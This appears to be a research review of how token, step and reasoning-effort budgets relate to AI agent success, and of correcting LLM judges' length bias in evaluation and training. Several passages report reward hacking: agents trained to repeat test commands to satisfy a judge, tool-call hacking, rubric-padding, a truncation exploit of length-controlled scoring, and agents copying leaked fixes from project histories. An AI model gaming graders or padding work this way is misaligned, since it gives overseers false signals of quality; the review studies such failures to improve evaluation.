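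| One task, different agents | Mehtiyev and Assunção | Solvers averaged 44.0 steps and failures 39.6, and solvers took more steps on 63% of contested tasks | Better agents may habitually take more steps |
| One agent, one task, four attempts | Bai and colleagues | Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next, then levelled off | Early mistakes can make a run both longer and more likely to fail |

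## When does spending more cause success?

Spending more causes success when an agent would otherwise run out of budget while it could still make progress. In experiments that set the budget, the effect is large on short coding repairs and mixed on other tasks. Logs of ordinary runs are weaker evidence because several other factors affect how spending correlates with success, and one of them can make long runs fail more often even when every extra attempt helps.

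### What else links spending and success?

Task difficulty and agent ability each affect both spending and success, as the example of the careful and the hasty agent showed. Comparing runs on the same task removes only the effect of difficulty, and comparing runs by the same agent removes only the effect of ability. Rombaut (2026) notes in *Inside the Scaffold* that earlier studies of coding agents, including the one by Majgaonkar and colleagues, ran different agents with different language models. A difference between two agents could therefore come from the model or from the program around it.

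The effect of spending more is harder to measure when an agent stops as soon as it succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a bug has a 40% chance of fixing it, and the agent stops once its tests pass or after four attempts. Its success rate would be 40% with one attempt allowed, 64% with two, 78% with three and 87% with four. With four allowed, successful runs would average 1.9 attempts, while every failed run would take four. Longer runs would therefore fail more often in the logs, even though allowing more attempts raises the success rate. Adjusting for task and agent doesn't help, and neither does repeating one task with one agent, because failed attempts make the run longer. An experimenter can avoid the problem by setting different limits and comparing all the runs under each.

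Step limits create a similar link. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at first with a limit of 60 turns. That limit stopped 112 runs, and 108 of them finished when Smékal repeated them with a limit of 120. Under the higher limit, 85 of the 2,475 runs in the main analysis failed. The lower limit would probably have more than doubled the number of failures, and every added failure would have been 60 turns long. Rerunning the stopped runs with a higher limit corrects this, but adjusting for task or agent does not. Rombaut notes that a finding that shorter runs succeed more often could mean that the agent searches efficiently, that its program ends runs early, or that it has a low step limit.

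Discarding the runs that hit a limit makes the comparison more misleading. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that had a fixed token budget. On airline customer service with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the team succeeded in 62.7% of conversations and the single agent in 78.7%. Among the team's conversations that ended within budget, the success rate was 85%. Dropping the team's other conversations would therefore make it look 6 points better than the single agent, when it was 16 points worse. Counting every run prevents this error, but assigning budgets at random doesn't, because the runs are discarded after the assignment.

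Selecting tasks by outcome also changes the measured effect of spending more. A gain of 50 points on 10 contested tasks is a gain of 5 points on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the developer pays for tokens on all 100. Task effects don't correct this, so the result needs to include the uncontested tasks. A sample of tasks that the agent always solves has the opposite problem. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five reasoning-effort settings, although on one of them the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The paper acknowledges that these tasks left no room for a higher score.

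### What a high share of explained variance leaves out

The share of variance that spending explains measures how closely the results follow a line, not how steep the line is. If success rates are 50.0%, 50.5% and 51.0% at budgets of 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the logarithm of the budget explains all of the variance, but doubling the budget raises the success rate by only half a percentage point.

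A large effect can also explain very little variance. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), a token cap lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%. The cap explains only about 4% of the variance in individual outcomes, because many runs succeeded with it and many failed without it. The 20-point drop is still much more useful to someone choosing a budget than Anthropic's finding that token usage explained 80% of the variance on BrowseComp, which doesn't show how much success changes as token usage increases.

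The share also depends on which results are analysed and which other variables the regression includes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, fitted a regression to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design. The regression explained 37% of the variance in results held back from the fitting. Model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents together explained 36%, so the measures of coordination, including how much extra work it took, added almost nothing. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier version of the study, with 180 combinations and four benchmarks instead of six, and reports 51%.

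### Capping tokens

Nabi and colleagues tested their cap of 1,532 tokens on 136 short Python programs, each with one bug, and ran an open coding model four times on each. After every attempt, the model received only the number of hidden tests that had passed. The cap was enough for roughly two attempts. Runs without the cap had only a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. The 95% interval for the loss from the cap was 15 to 25 points.

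Most of the extra tokens in the uncapped runs achieved nothing, but some led to success. Of 544 runs, 144 failed and 136 reached the safety ceiling. These must be largely the same runs, since an agent that has solved the task has no reason to continue. The cap reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also stopped runs that would have succeeded on a later attempt. An analyst with only the uncapped logs would see that nearly all the longest runs failed and might wrongly conclude that the extra tokens never helped.

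On another 18 programs, the success rate was 63.0% with a cap that allowed about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. If every attempt had an independent 63% chance of success, the rate would be 86% with two attempts and 98% with four. The slower rise suggests that the tasks still unsolved after one attempt are harder, so each further attempt adds less to the success rate.

Small changes to a prompt can distort such experiments. Under the same cap, telling the agent its budget raised success by 4.4 points over a prompt with no added sentence, but adding an unrelated sentence saying the task was part of a batch raised it by 7.2 points. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, the researchers would have credited the budget announcement with a benefit.

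The effect of a larger budget varies more on longer tasks. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper tool, and many runs used up the budget. When the researchers let agents continue past it, some improved substantially, but most of the tools still performed worse than the original model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens on cybersecurity tasks. Gains slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens, and one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on the harder benchmark, Cybench. Such simulations assume that an agent would behave the same way under a real limit. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, announcing a budget had only a small effect, which gives this assumption some support, at least for short tasks.

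*PACE* (2026) tested agents that plan physical actions at ten reasoning-token budgets. The success rate rose to 14% at 2,400 tokens, with diminishing returns and dips at 450 and 900 tokens. With 100 trials per budget, the margin of error at 14% is about 7 percentage points, so the dips may be due to chance.

### Changing the task description

Smékal changed spending indirectly, by varying how much information the agent received about the task. Each of the five tasks had twelve descriptions, ranging from a full specification to a short user story or raw test output. One description revealed the fix, and Smékal excluded it from the main analysis. The model, Kimi K3, ran 15 times with each description at each of three levels of thinking effort.

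Cutting the full specification down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%). The success rate changed by −1.9 points (interval −7.4 to +3.6), so there was no clear effect on success, but a moderate loss is still possible.

The agent probably used the extra spending to work out what the short description had left out. The 60-turn limit stopped runs with sparse descriptions more often than others, and nearly all the stopped runs finished when they had more turns. If agents spend more when they start with less information, spending can be necessary for success without being correlated with it.

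The cost of identical reruns had a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If a typical run costs $1.00 and costs follow a log-normal distribution, about two-thirds of reruns cost between $0.75 and $1.34. None of the descriptions clearly changed this spread. A difference of a third between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one set-up costs more than another.

Raising the thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the average cost by 4.8. Success could hardly improve on four of the five tasks, because the agent already solved them at least 98% of the time. The fifth task gave the agent an unstructured description of a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. More thinking made up for the poor description, raising the share of runs that fixed the bug from 47% at low effort to about 99% at the two higher levels.

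### Changing the reasoning effort

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared higher and lower reasoning effort for four models in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Those 21 include ties, so they don't establish the abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, and 21 out of 36 is well within chance if effort had no effect. The high setting gave the Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The result is evidence against a consistent benefit from higher effort for these 2025 models, but weak evidence of harm.

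In the same study, token usage and accuracy were positively correlated on six of the nine benchmarks. Both results can be true if more capable models tend to use more tokens, while increasing a given model's effort does little to improve accuracy.

A newer paper, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), found larger gains when it tested eight models on terminal tasks and on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. Some of these gains may be unreliable because the original SWE-bench Pro environment contained project histories in which an agent could find the correct fix. The researchers also built a version without those histories and with restricted internet access. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from each model's lowest reasoning setting to the highest one tested.

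| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Pro, original | SWE-bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | +21 | +45 | +9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +9 | +16 | +11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +6 | +16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +18 | +25 | −7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | +5 | −11 |
| Inkling | +6 | +48 | +30 |
| Kimi K3 | −4 | +27 | +16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +13 | +25 | +18 |
| Average | +9 | +26 | +8 |

About two-thirds of the average gain on SWE-bench Pro disappeared in the corrected version. GPT-5.6-sol had read the correct fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest, so this model's extra spending had largely improved its search for the answer. The figures for single models are rough, because each agent attempted each task once per setting and SWE-bench Pro had only 44 tasks. The scoring also counts a correct solution as a failure if the run costs more than $5, which may hide some of the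 benefit of high effort.

Checking one's work is also correlated with success but doesn't always cause it. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed when they verified a solution. When Sun and colleagues raised the effort setting on corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents verified more even on tasks they passed at both the lowest and highest settings or failed at both, where the extra checking didn't change the outcome.

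On easy tasks, which a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off can also waste money. On these tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, averaging 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at low effort and retrying at the highest only after a verified failure, which matched or beat the highest setting throughout. But this policy allows a second attempt whenever the first fails, so part of its advantage comes from the retry and not from a better choice of effort.

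An effort setting also changes how an agent works, as well as how many tokens it uses. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort led to more turns on SWE-bench Verified, but to more reasoning within about the same number of turns on a customer-service benchmark. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks where the agent had to notice a problem that nobody had assigned, Kimi wrote 26% more output tokens at high effort but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. Its success rate fell from 52% to 27%, apparently because it read less of the shared workspace.

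More reasoning can help a lot when success depends on searching systematically. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at its lowest tested effort and 100% at its highest, and its token use barely changed because it made fewer failed searches. When agents built statistical models in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), higher effort clearly increased resource use but improved only some measures of quality.

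### One agent or several?

Using a team of agents is another way to spend more on a task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across nine models, with the same tools and prompts. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631 and a single agent scored 0.349, an improvement of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, teams did 2% to 15% worse, and on web browsing the best team did 9% better.

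Kim and colleagues attribute this to whether the work can be split into independent parts. Several agents can examine a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. But to craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then places the materials, then crafts the item, so adding teammates mostly adds messages.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of spending more. The researchers matched the maximum number of iterations, but the teams' measured overhead was still 58% to 515% above the single agent. The paper describes this overhead as messages in one place and tokens in another, but it appears to be based on turns. Yang and Shi quote 27.7 turns for the coordinated team and 7.2 for the single agent, a 285% increase that matches the overhead Kim and colleagues give for that team. The gain on financial analysis could therefore come partly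 from doing more work. The losses on PlanCraft are easier to interpret, because the teams did worse despite the extra work.

Yang and Shi instead enforced an output-token budget on each conversation, shared by all agents in a team. The budget was large enough that it would not have stopped any of the single agent's runs. In customer service, the team's success rate was 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). Without the budget, the team at best equalled the single agent, while its median token use was 5.5 times as high. A better-designed team might do better, because this one's coordinator couldn't see the tool definitions and only about a quarter of the changes it ordered went through exactly as written.

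Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams help mainly when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi show why a simple plot of gains against single-agent scores can't test this. If a single agent's measured score is 5 points too high by luck, the team's apparent gain is 5 points too low. If noise made up 20% of the variance in single-agent scores, the regression slope would be about −0.2 even if the true gain were the same for every agent. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether stronger agents gain less.

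### How to read a reported correlation

If each data point is a model's average over a benchmark, differences in ability between models can produce the whole correlation between spending and success. If each point is a single run and the runs cover many tasks, differences in task difficulty can produce it. The definition of spending also matters, since Kimi K3.1 Pro increased its output tokens while cutting its tool calls.

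A reader should then check what the researchers held fixed. If they changed the model, the prompt or the number of agents along with the budget, any difference in results has several possible explanations. Even apparently trivial changes can matter. In one experiment, an unrelated sentence made a 7-point difference.

The most informative question is often who decided when a run should stop. If the agent decided, it may have used more tokens because it was failing. If the experimenter set a limit, comparing all runs under different limits shows the limit's effect, but comparing long and short runs under the same limit does not.

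The correlation between length and success can also depend on whether outcomes are verified by tests or judged by a model. If a judge wrongly passes a larger share of long failures than of short ones, longer runs can appear more successful even when long and short runs succeed equally often. Verified outcomes avoid this bias, but a test suite will also pass an agent that used its extra tokens to find and copy the answer.

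## How can graders be kept from rewarding length?

Tests and other verified outcomes remove a judge's length bias most reliably, because the judge no longer decides which agents succeeded. For work that nobody can test, evaluators can correct the scores afterwards, change what the judge reads, or change its instructions. Statistical correction has the longest track record, but without outside evidence of quality it also removes credit that longer work deserves. Rewarding length and undervaluing good longer work both matter more in training, where an agent learns to produce whatever the grader rewards.

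### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Models could raise it simply by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, they fitted

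P(judge prefers m) = logistic[θ_m − θ_b + φ_{m,b} tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x],

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently.

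To remove the effect of length, they set Δ to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × E_x{logistic[θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]}.

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, its length term is typically +0.4, and instructions make no difference. Its raw win rate is logistic(0), or 50%, and its length-controlled win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible.

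| Model | Raw win rate: concise / ordinary / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / ordinary / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (also the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

For GPT-4 preview, the correction cut the benefit of being detailed from 14.3 points to 1.6, and the penalty for being concise from 27.1 to 8.1. The remaining penalty could be leftover bias, or the concise answers could have omitted something useful. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). The correction needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the judge's existing verdicts.

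The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to their shortness, so the correction predicted that they would have done well at full length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ, as the published version does, reduced this to 12.2%.

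An agent that quits early on tasks it can't solve could benefit from the same flaw without anyone intending it. Its failures are short, so a length correction may credit it with successes it would never have had.

### What has changed since 2024?

The AlpacaEval judge clearly favoured longer answers, but many newer judges have little bias to correct. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested 15 judges on answers assembled from true and false statements, so they knew which five answers in each set of 30 were best. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The researchers ranked the answers from the judges' pairwise verdicts, with and without a correction for this elaboration.

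The correction raised the share of the five best answers ranked in the top five from 50% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and from 56% to 76% with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all five in the top five without the correction, although each judged only one to three sets. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favored shorter answers, the correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

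The correction made the judge less accurate where longer texts were rated higher in the reference data. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, the share of top summaries that the judge identified fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the share of top answers identified fell from 58% to 52%. Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also rewards detail, so part of that drop may come from removing a bias that the judge and the reference shared.

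Comparisons alone can't show which situation an evaluator is in. Xu and colleagues model a verdict between answers a and b as

log-odds(judge prefers a) = q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

where q is quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Add 0.5 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract 0.5 from c, and every predicted verdict stays the same. An unbiased judge of good long answers and a biased judge of mediocre ones therefore produce identical data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave Xu and colleagues no information about c. Their correction worked on the constructed answers because it assumed that quality and elaboration were unrelated, which was true there by design.

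AlpacaEval's regression can estimate a length effect because it gives each model one level of quality instead of a separate level for every answer. This assumes that, after adjusting for the difficulty of the instruction, a model's unusually long answers are no better relative to the baseline's than its unusually short ones.

Xu and colleagues found two solutions. One is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, as in a padding test. Quality then cancels out, so the comparison measures c directly. The other is to collect some trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten trusted verdicts per set, this rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, but it applied it in only 34% of the sets where length was irrelevant. That rose to 59% with 40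 verdicts, which cost about $0.14 from a strong judge, ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation.

### Adapting the correction to agents

AlpacaEval takes its reference length from the baseline's answer. An agent's task may need 10 steps or 200, so each task needs its own reference length, such as the median over all agents. With the length slope λ from the earlier regression, which has separate constants for each task and agent, the adjusted score of a run would be

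S_tar − λ(ln L_tar − ln L_t),

where L_tar is the run's length and L_t is the reference for task t. AlpacaEval also estimates a separate length effect for each model from 805 comparisons. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks, so a single slope for all agents would be more stable. This adaptation appears to be untested.

The units are the same as for measuring the bias, with words used to adjust for wordiness and steps or tool calls to adjust for effort. Adjusting for total tokens would mostly penalise an agent for re-reading its own history.

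The regression must also include the verified outcome. Suppose the judge is perfectly accurate and two agents differ only in how often they test their fixes. Runs without this testing take 10 steps and succeed 60% of the time, while runs with it take 20 steps and succeed 80% of the time.

| | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with extra testing | 20% | 80% |
| True success rate | 64% | 76% |
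| Average score from the accurate judge | 64% | 76% |
| Score after adjustment to 10 steps | 60% | 60% |

Without verified outcomes, the regression estimates that doubling a run's length raises its score by 20 points. The adjustment deducts those 20 points from every long run and removes the careful agent's lead, even though the judge was not biased. Adding task and agent effects doesn't prevent this, because each agent's longer runs really are better. When the regression includes the verified outcome, λ is zero and neither score changes.

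If the judge added an undeserved 5 points to every long run, the regression without outcomes would deduct 25 points, while the one with outcomes would deduct the correct 5. An evaluator who can verify only some tasks could estimate the slope on those and apply it to the rest, if the judge behaves similarly on both. If no tasks can be verified, a padding test is a safer way to estimate the slope.

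### Tests, rubrics and instructions

Verifying outcomes with tests avoids length bias for the part of the work the tests cover, but somebody has to write the tests, and they don't detect waste. Evaluators can combine tests with a model judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check the conditions that a program can decide and leaves the others to a model judge.

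Itemised rubrics are the usual alternative for open-ended work. They improved judges' agreement with experts on research reports, and Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant padding earned no detectable credit under RubricAtlas's checkpoints. But with most rubrics, graders check only whether an answer contains something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items for medical and scientific questions. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Under such rubrics, adding material raises an answer's score if it satisfies another item and lowers it little if it doesn't.

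An evaluator could add rubric items that deduct marks for repetition, unrequested features or tool calls whose results the agent never used. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest more negative criteria but leave testing this to future work. Grading items one at a time is expensive because each item needs its own call to the judge, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes.

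A rubric can make a judge agree with people more often while strengthening its preference for length. Soumik combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step analysis and ran each comparison in both orders, which doubled the number of calls. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its length score on the expansion pairs also rose, from −0.12 to +0.14. Llama's agreement rose from 65.0% to 69.5%, and its length score from +0.44 to +0.56. The faulty pairs described earlier make the size of these scores uncertain. None of the strategies Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in all five judges.

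The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length, but no one appears to have measured its effect on judges of agent runs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reminds human annotators that longer reports are not automatically better and that padding should count against a report. A model judge may not follow such a reminder, or may overapply it and mark down necessary detail. An evaluator who adds one should rerun the padding test and check that the judge still prefers a complete answer to a truncated one.

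A more elaborate approach uses a second model to detect bias in the verdict and prompt the judge to reconsider. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained such a detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* and tested it on school mathematics problems. The right answer was a bare number, and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139 tokens. With the detector, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 20.2% to 92.0%.

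Llama's gain can't come only from removing bias. Yang and colleagues' consistency figures imply that Llama alone was right on at most 52% of the original pairs, in which both answers showed their working. The detector is itself a reasoning model and probably solved many of the problems for Llama, which is useful but means paying for a second judge. A simpler detector, trained on yes-or-no labels without explanations, scored zero on a test set where the longer answer was always right. It had apparently learned to treat any choice of the longer answer as biased.

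### Matching lengths and hiding effort

Comparing only runs of similar length avoids the regression's assumptions but discards data. Dubois and colleagues tried a related method that computes the win rate separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two rates. This reduced the effect of prompts for brevity or detail on scores, but not as much as the regression did, and the truncation attack raised the win rate by 40.8 points. If only 5 of 100 answers are longer than the baseline's, those five determine half the score.

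Evaluators can also remove signs of effort from what the judge reads. The guidelines for annotators of research reports call for removing model names and generation metadata. For an agent run, an evaluator could delete step numbers, token counts and the closing message in which the agent describes its thoroughness. There seems to be no published measurement of how much this reduces length bias.

Removing more than that can make the judge miss faults, as Mohammadi's judge did in steps it could not see. As a compromise, the judge could grade the final result first, without the record of the run, and then use the record to answer separate questions about safety and waste. This is also untested, and it would work only where the judge can assess the result without knowing how the agent reached it.

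### Reporting cost beside success

If an evaluator subtracts a penalty for waste from the score, the size of the penalty can decide which agent wins. Suppose that agent A solves 80% of tasks at an average of $2.00 each, and agent B solves 70% at $0.50. Agent A scores higher unless the penalty exceeds about 6.7 percentage points per dollar.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
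| Success rate | 80 | 70 | A |
| Success minus 5 points per dollar | 70 | 67.5 | A |
| Success minus 10 points per dollar | 60 | 65 | B |
| Cost per solved task | $2.50 | $0.71 | B |

Over 100 tasks, agent A solves 10 more than agent B and costs $150 more, so each additional success costs $15. If a combined score subtracts a cost penalty from the success rate, the ranking changes when the penalty reaches 6.7 percentage points per dollar of average cost per task. A company that would lose $500 from an unsolved task should choose A, and one that would lose $2 should choose B. Each company can make that decision from the separate success rates and costs, but not from a single combined score. Asking a judge for one overall grade that takes efficiency into account is even worse, because nobody knows what penalty the judge applied.

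The costs should include failed runs, and a comparison at equal cost is often more informative than either figure alone. Kadam also scores correctness, maintainability, speed and security separately. In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques for improving generated code, 51 did better than a single attempt by the model on the quality they were meant to improve. Only one clearly beat a baseline that generates several programs and keeps the best, and about one would be expected to do so by chance.

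### When the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more common. Kadam's review describes a classic 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for most of the reward gains in models trained on human preferences. They traced this to the reward models.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, can turn a slight bias into a strong signal. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm converts the reward r of each attempt into an advantage,

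A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose that four attempts all succeed and a judge gives 0.80 to the two short ones and 0.82 to the two long ones. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the short attempts get −1 and the long ones +1. If two attempts had failed with a reward of 0 and two had succeeded with a reward of 1, the advantages would be exactly the same. Within its group, a bias of 0.02 pushes the model towards length as hard as a difference between failure and success pushes it towards success. Random variation in the judge's scores weakens the push in any one group, but it averages out over many groups and the bias doesn't.

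The original form of GRPO also has a length effect even without a judge, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A failed attempt with an advantage of −1 receives −1/1,000 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and −1/4,000 if it has 4,000, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues (not the DeepResearch RewardBench team), who found that this lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones.

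#### Agents that learn to pad

*Lean4AgenticRL* has the most direct evidence that agents learn to perform useless work for a judge. Its reward combines the result of a task's tests with a smaller reward for completing each stage of a plan, and a model judge decides whether some of the stage conditions are met. If a condition requires repeated attempts to fix a problem, an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times.

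Wang, Friedland and colleagues therefore subtract reward for repeated or empty commands, which they detect with simple programs. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent without this penalty, it repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than an agent trained with the penalty. The agent trained without the penalty solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the one trained with it solved 56.0%. Before training, the agent solved 44.0%, so training helped even without the penalty. The comparison rests on two short training runs.

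The design shows why verified outcomes don't fully protect an agent in training. The stage rewards applied only to groups in which every attempt failed or at least three-quarters passed. When all attempts in a group pass or all fail, their test results are the same, so the stage rewards and penalties supply the entire advantage.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to act as agents, but they measured the effect on quality more fully. After training on medical questions with a strong grader, three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The judges without a rubric are also models and may have their own bias against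 long answers, but the drop in factual correctness suggests that the answers did get worse in some ways.

When a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward on medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric items that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Growth in length alone is weaker evidence. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes a research agent whose reward included a judge's rating of comprehensiveness. The agent's reports grew steadily longer during training, which the paper attributes to greater detail, though the growth could equally include padding. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found a more suspicious pattern in a model trained without a length penalty. The model's answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

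#### Needless calls without a biased judge

Agents also learn to make needless tool calls even when nobody rewards length. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that redundant calls increased steadily during ordinary GRPO training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes agents that ran many nearly identical searches, with no gain in accuracy, when no reward encouraged efficiency.

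*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called tool-call hacking, in which a research agent earns its reward for correctly formatted calls and a right answer, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. This definition suggests that evaluators could test for the failure by changing a tool result in a way that matters and checking whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes. If neither does, the call probably didn't contribute to the answer.

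Agents can waste a large share of their calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and found that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. This percentage relies on hindsight, because a search that finds nothing is removable once the answer is known, but the agent could not have known beforehand that it would find nothing.

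#### Penalties that go too far

The simplest defence in training is to penalise length or tool calls. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method called OTC-PO that reduced redundant calls this way without reducing accuracy. But *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help.

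*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found that applying a length penalty throughout training made an agent that judges code less effective. The agent's median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and its median number of turns from 10 to 7, but its rate of successful "hacks" (in programming contests, inputs that expose a faulty program) also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. The researchers switched to alternating periods with and without the penalty. Even when active, the penalty applies only to unusually long attempts that already earn at least 0.9 in reward, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, so an agent still struggling with a task is not penalized for trying longer.

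Other methods try to reduce only needless work. The method in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* checks during training which questions the model can already answer without tools. It reduced tool calls by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.85 points. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) scales each attempt's reward according to its length relative to others in its group, and reports shorter outputs with equal or better performance.

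Correcting the grader before training can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity could score concise wrong answers above correct longer ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether a grader's scores should be uncorrelated with length, since people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer.

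A better target is for the score to stay the same when only the wording gets longer. *CoLD* (2025) applies this to models that grade individual steps of mathematical reasoning. These models had given longer steps higher scores even when the meaning was the same. After the correction, a step and its lengthened version received much more similar scores. A grader that meets this standard can still reward an agent for running one more useful test.
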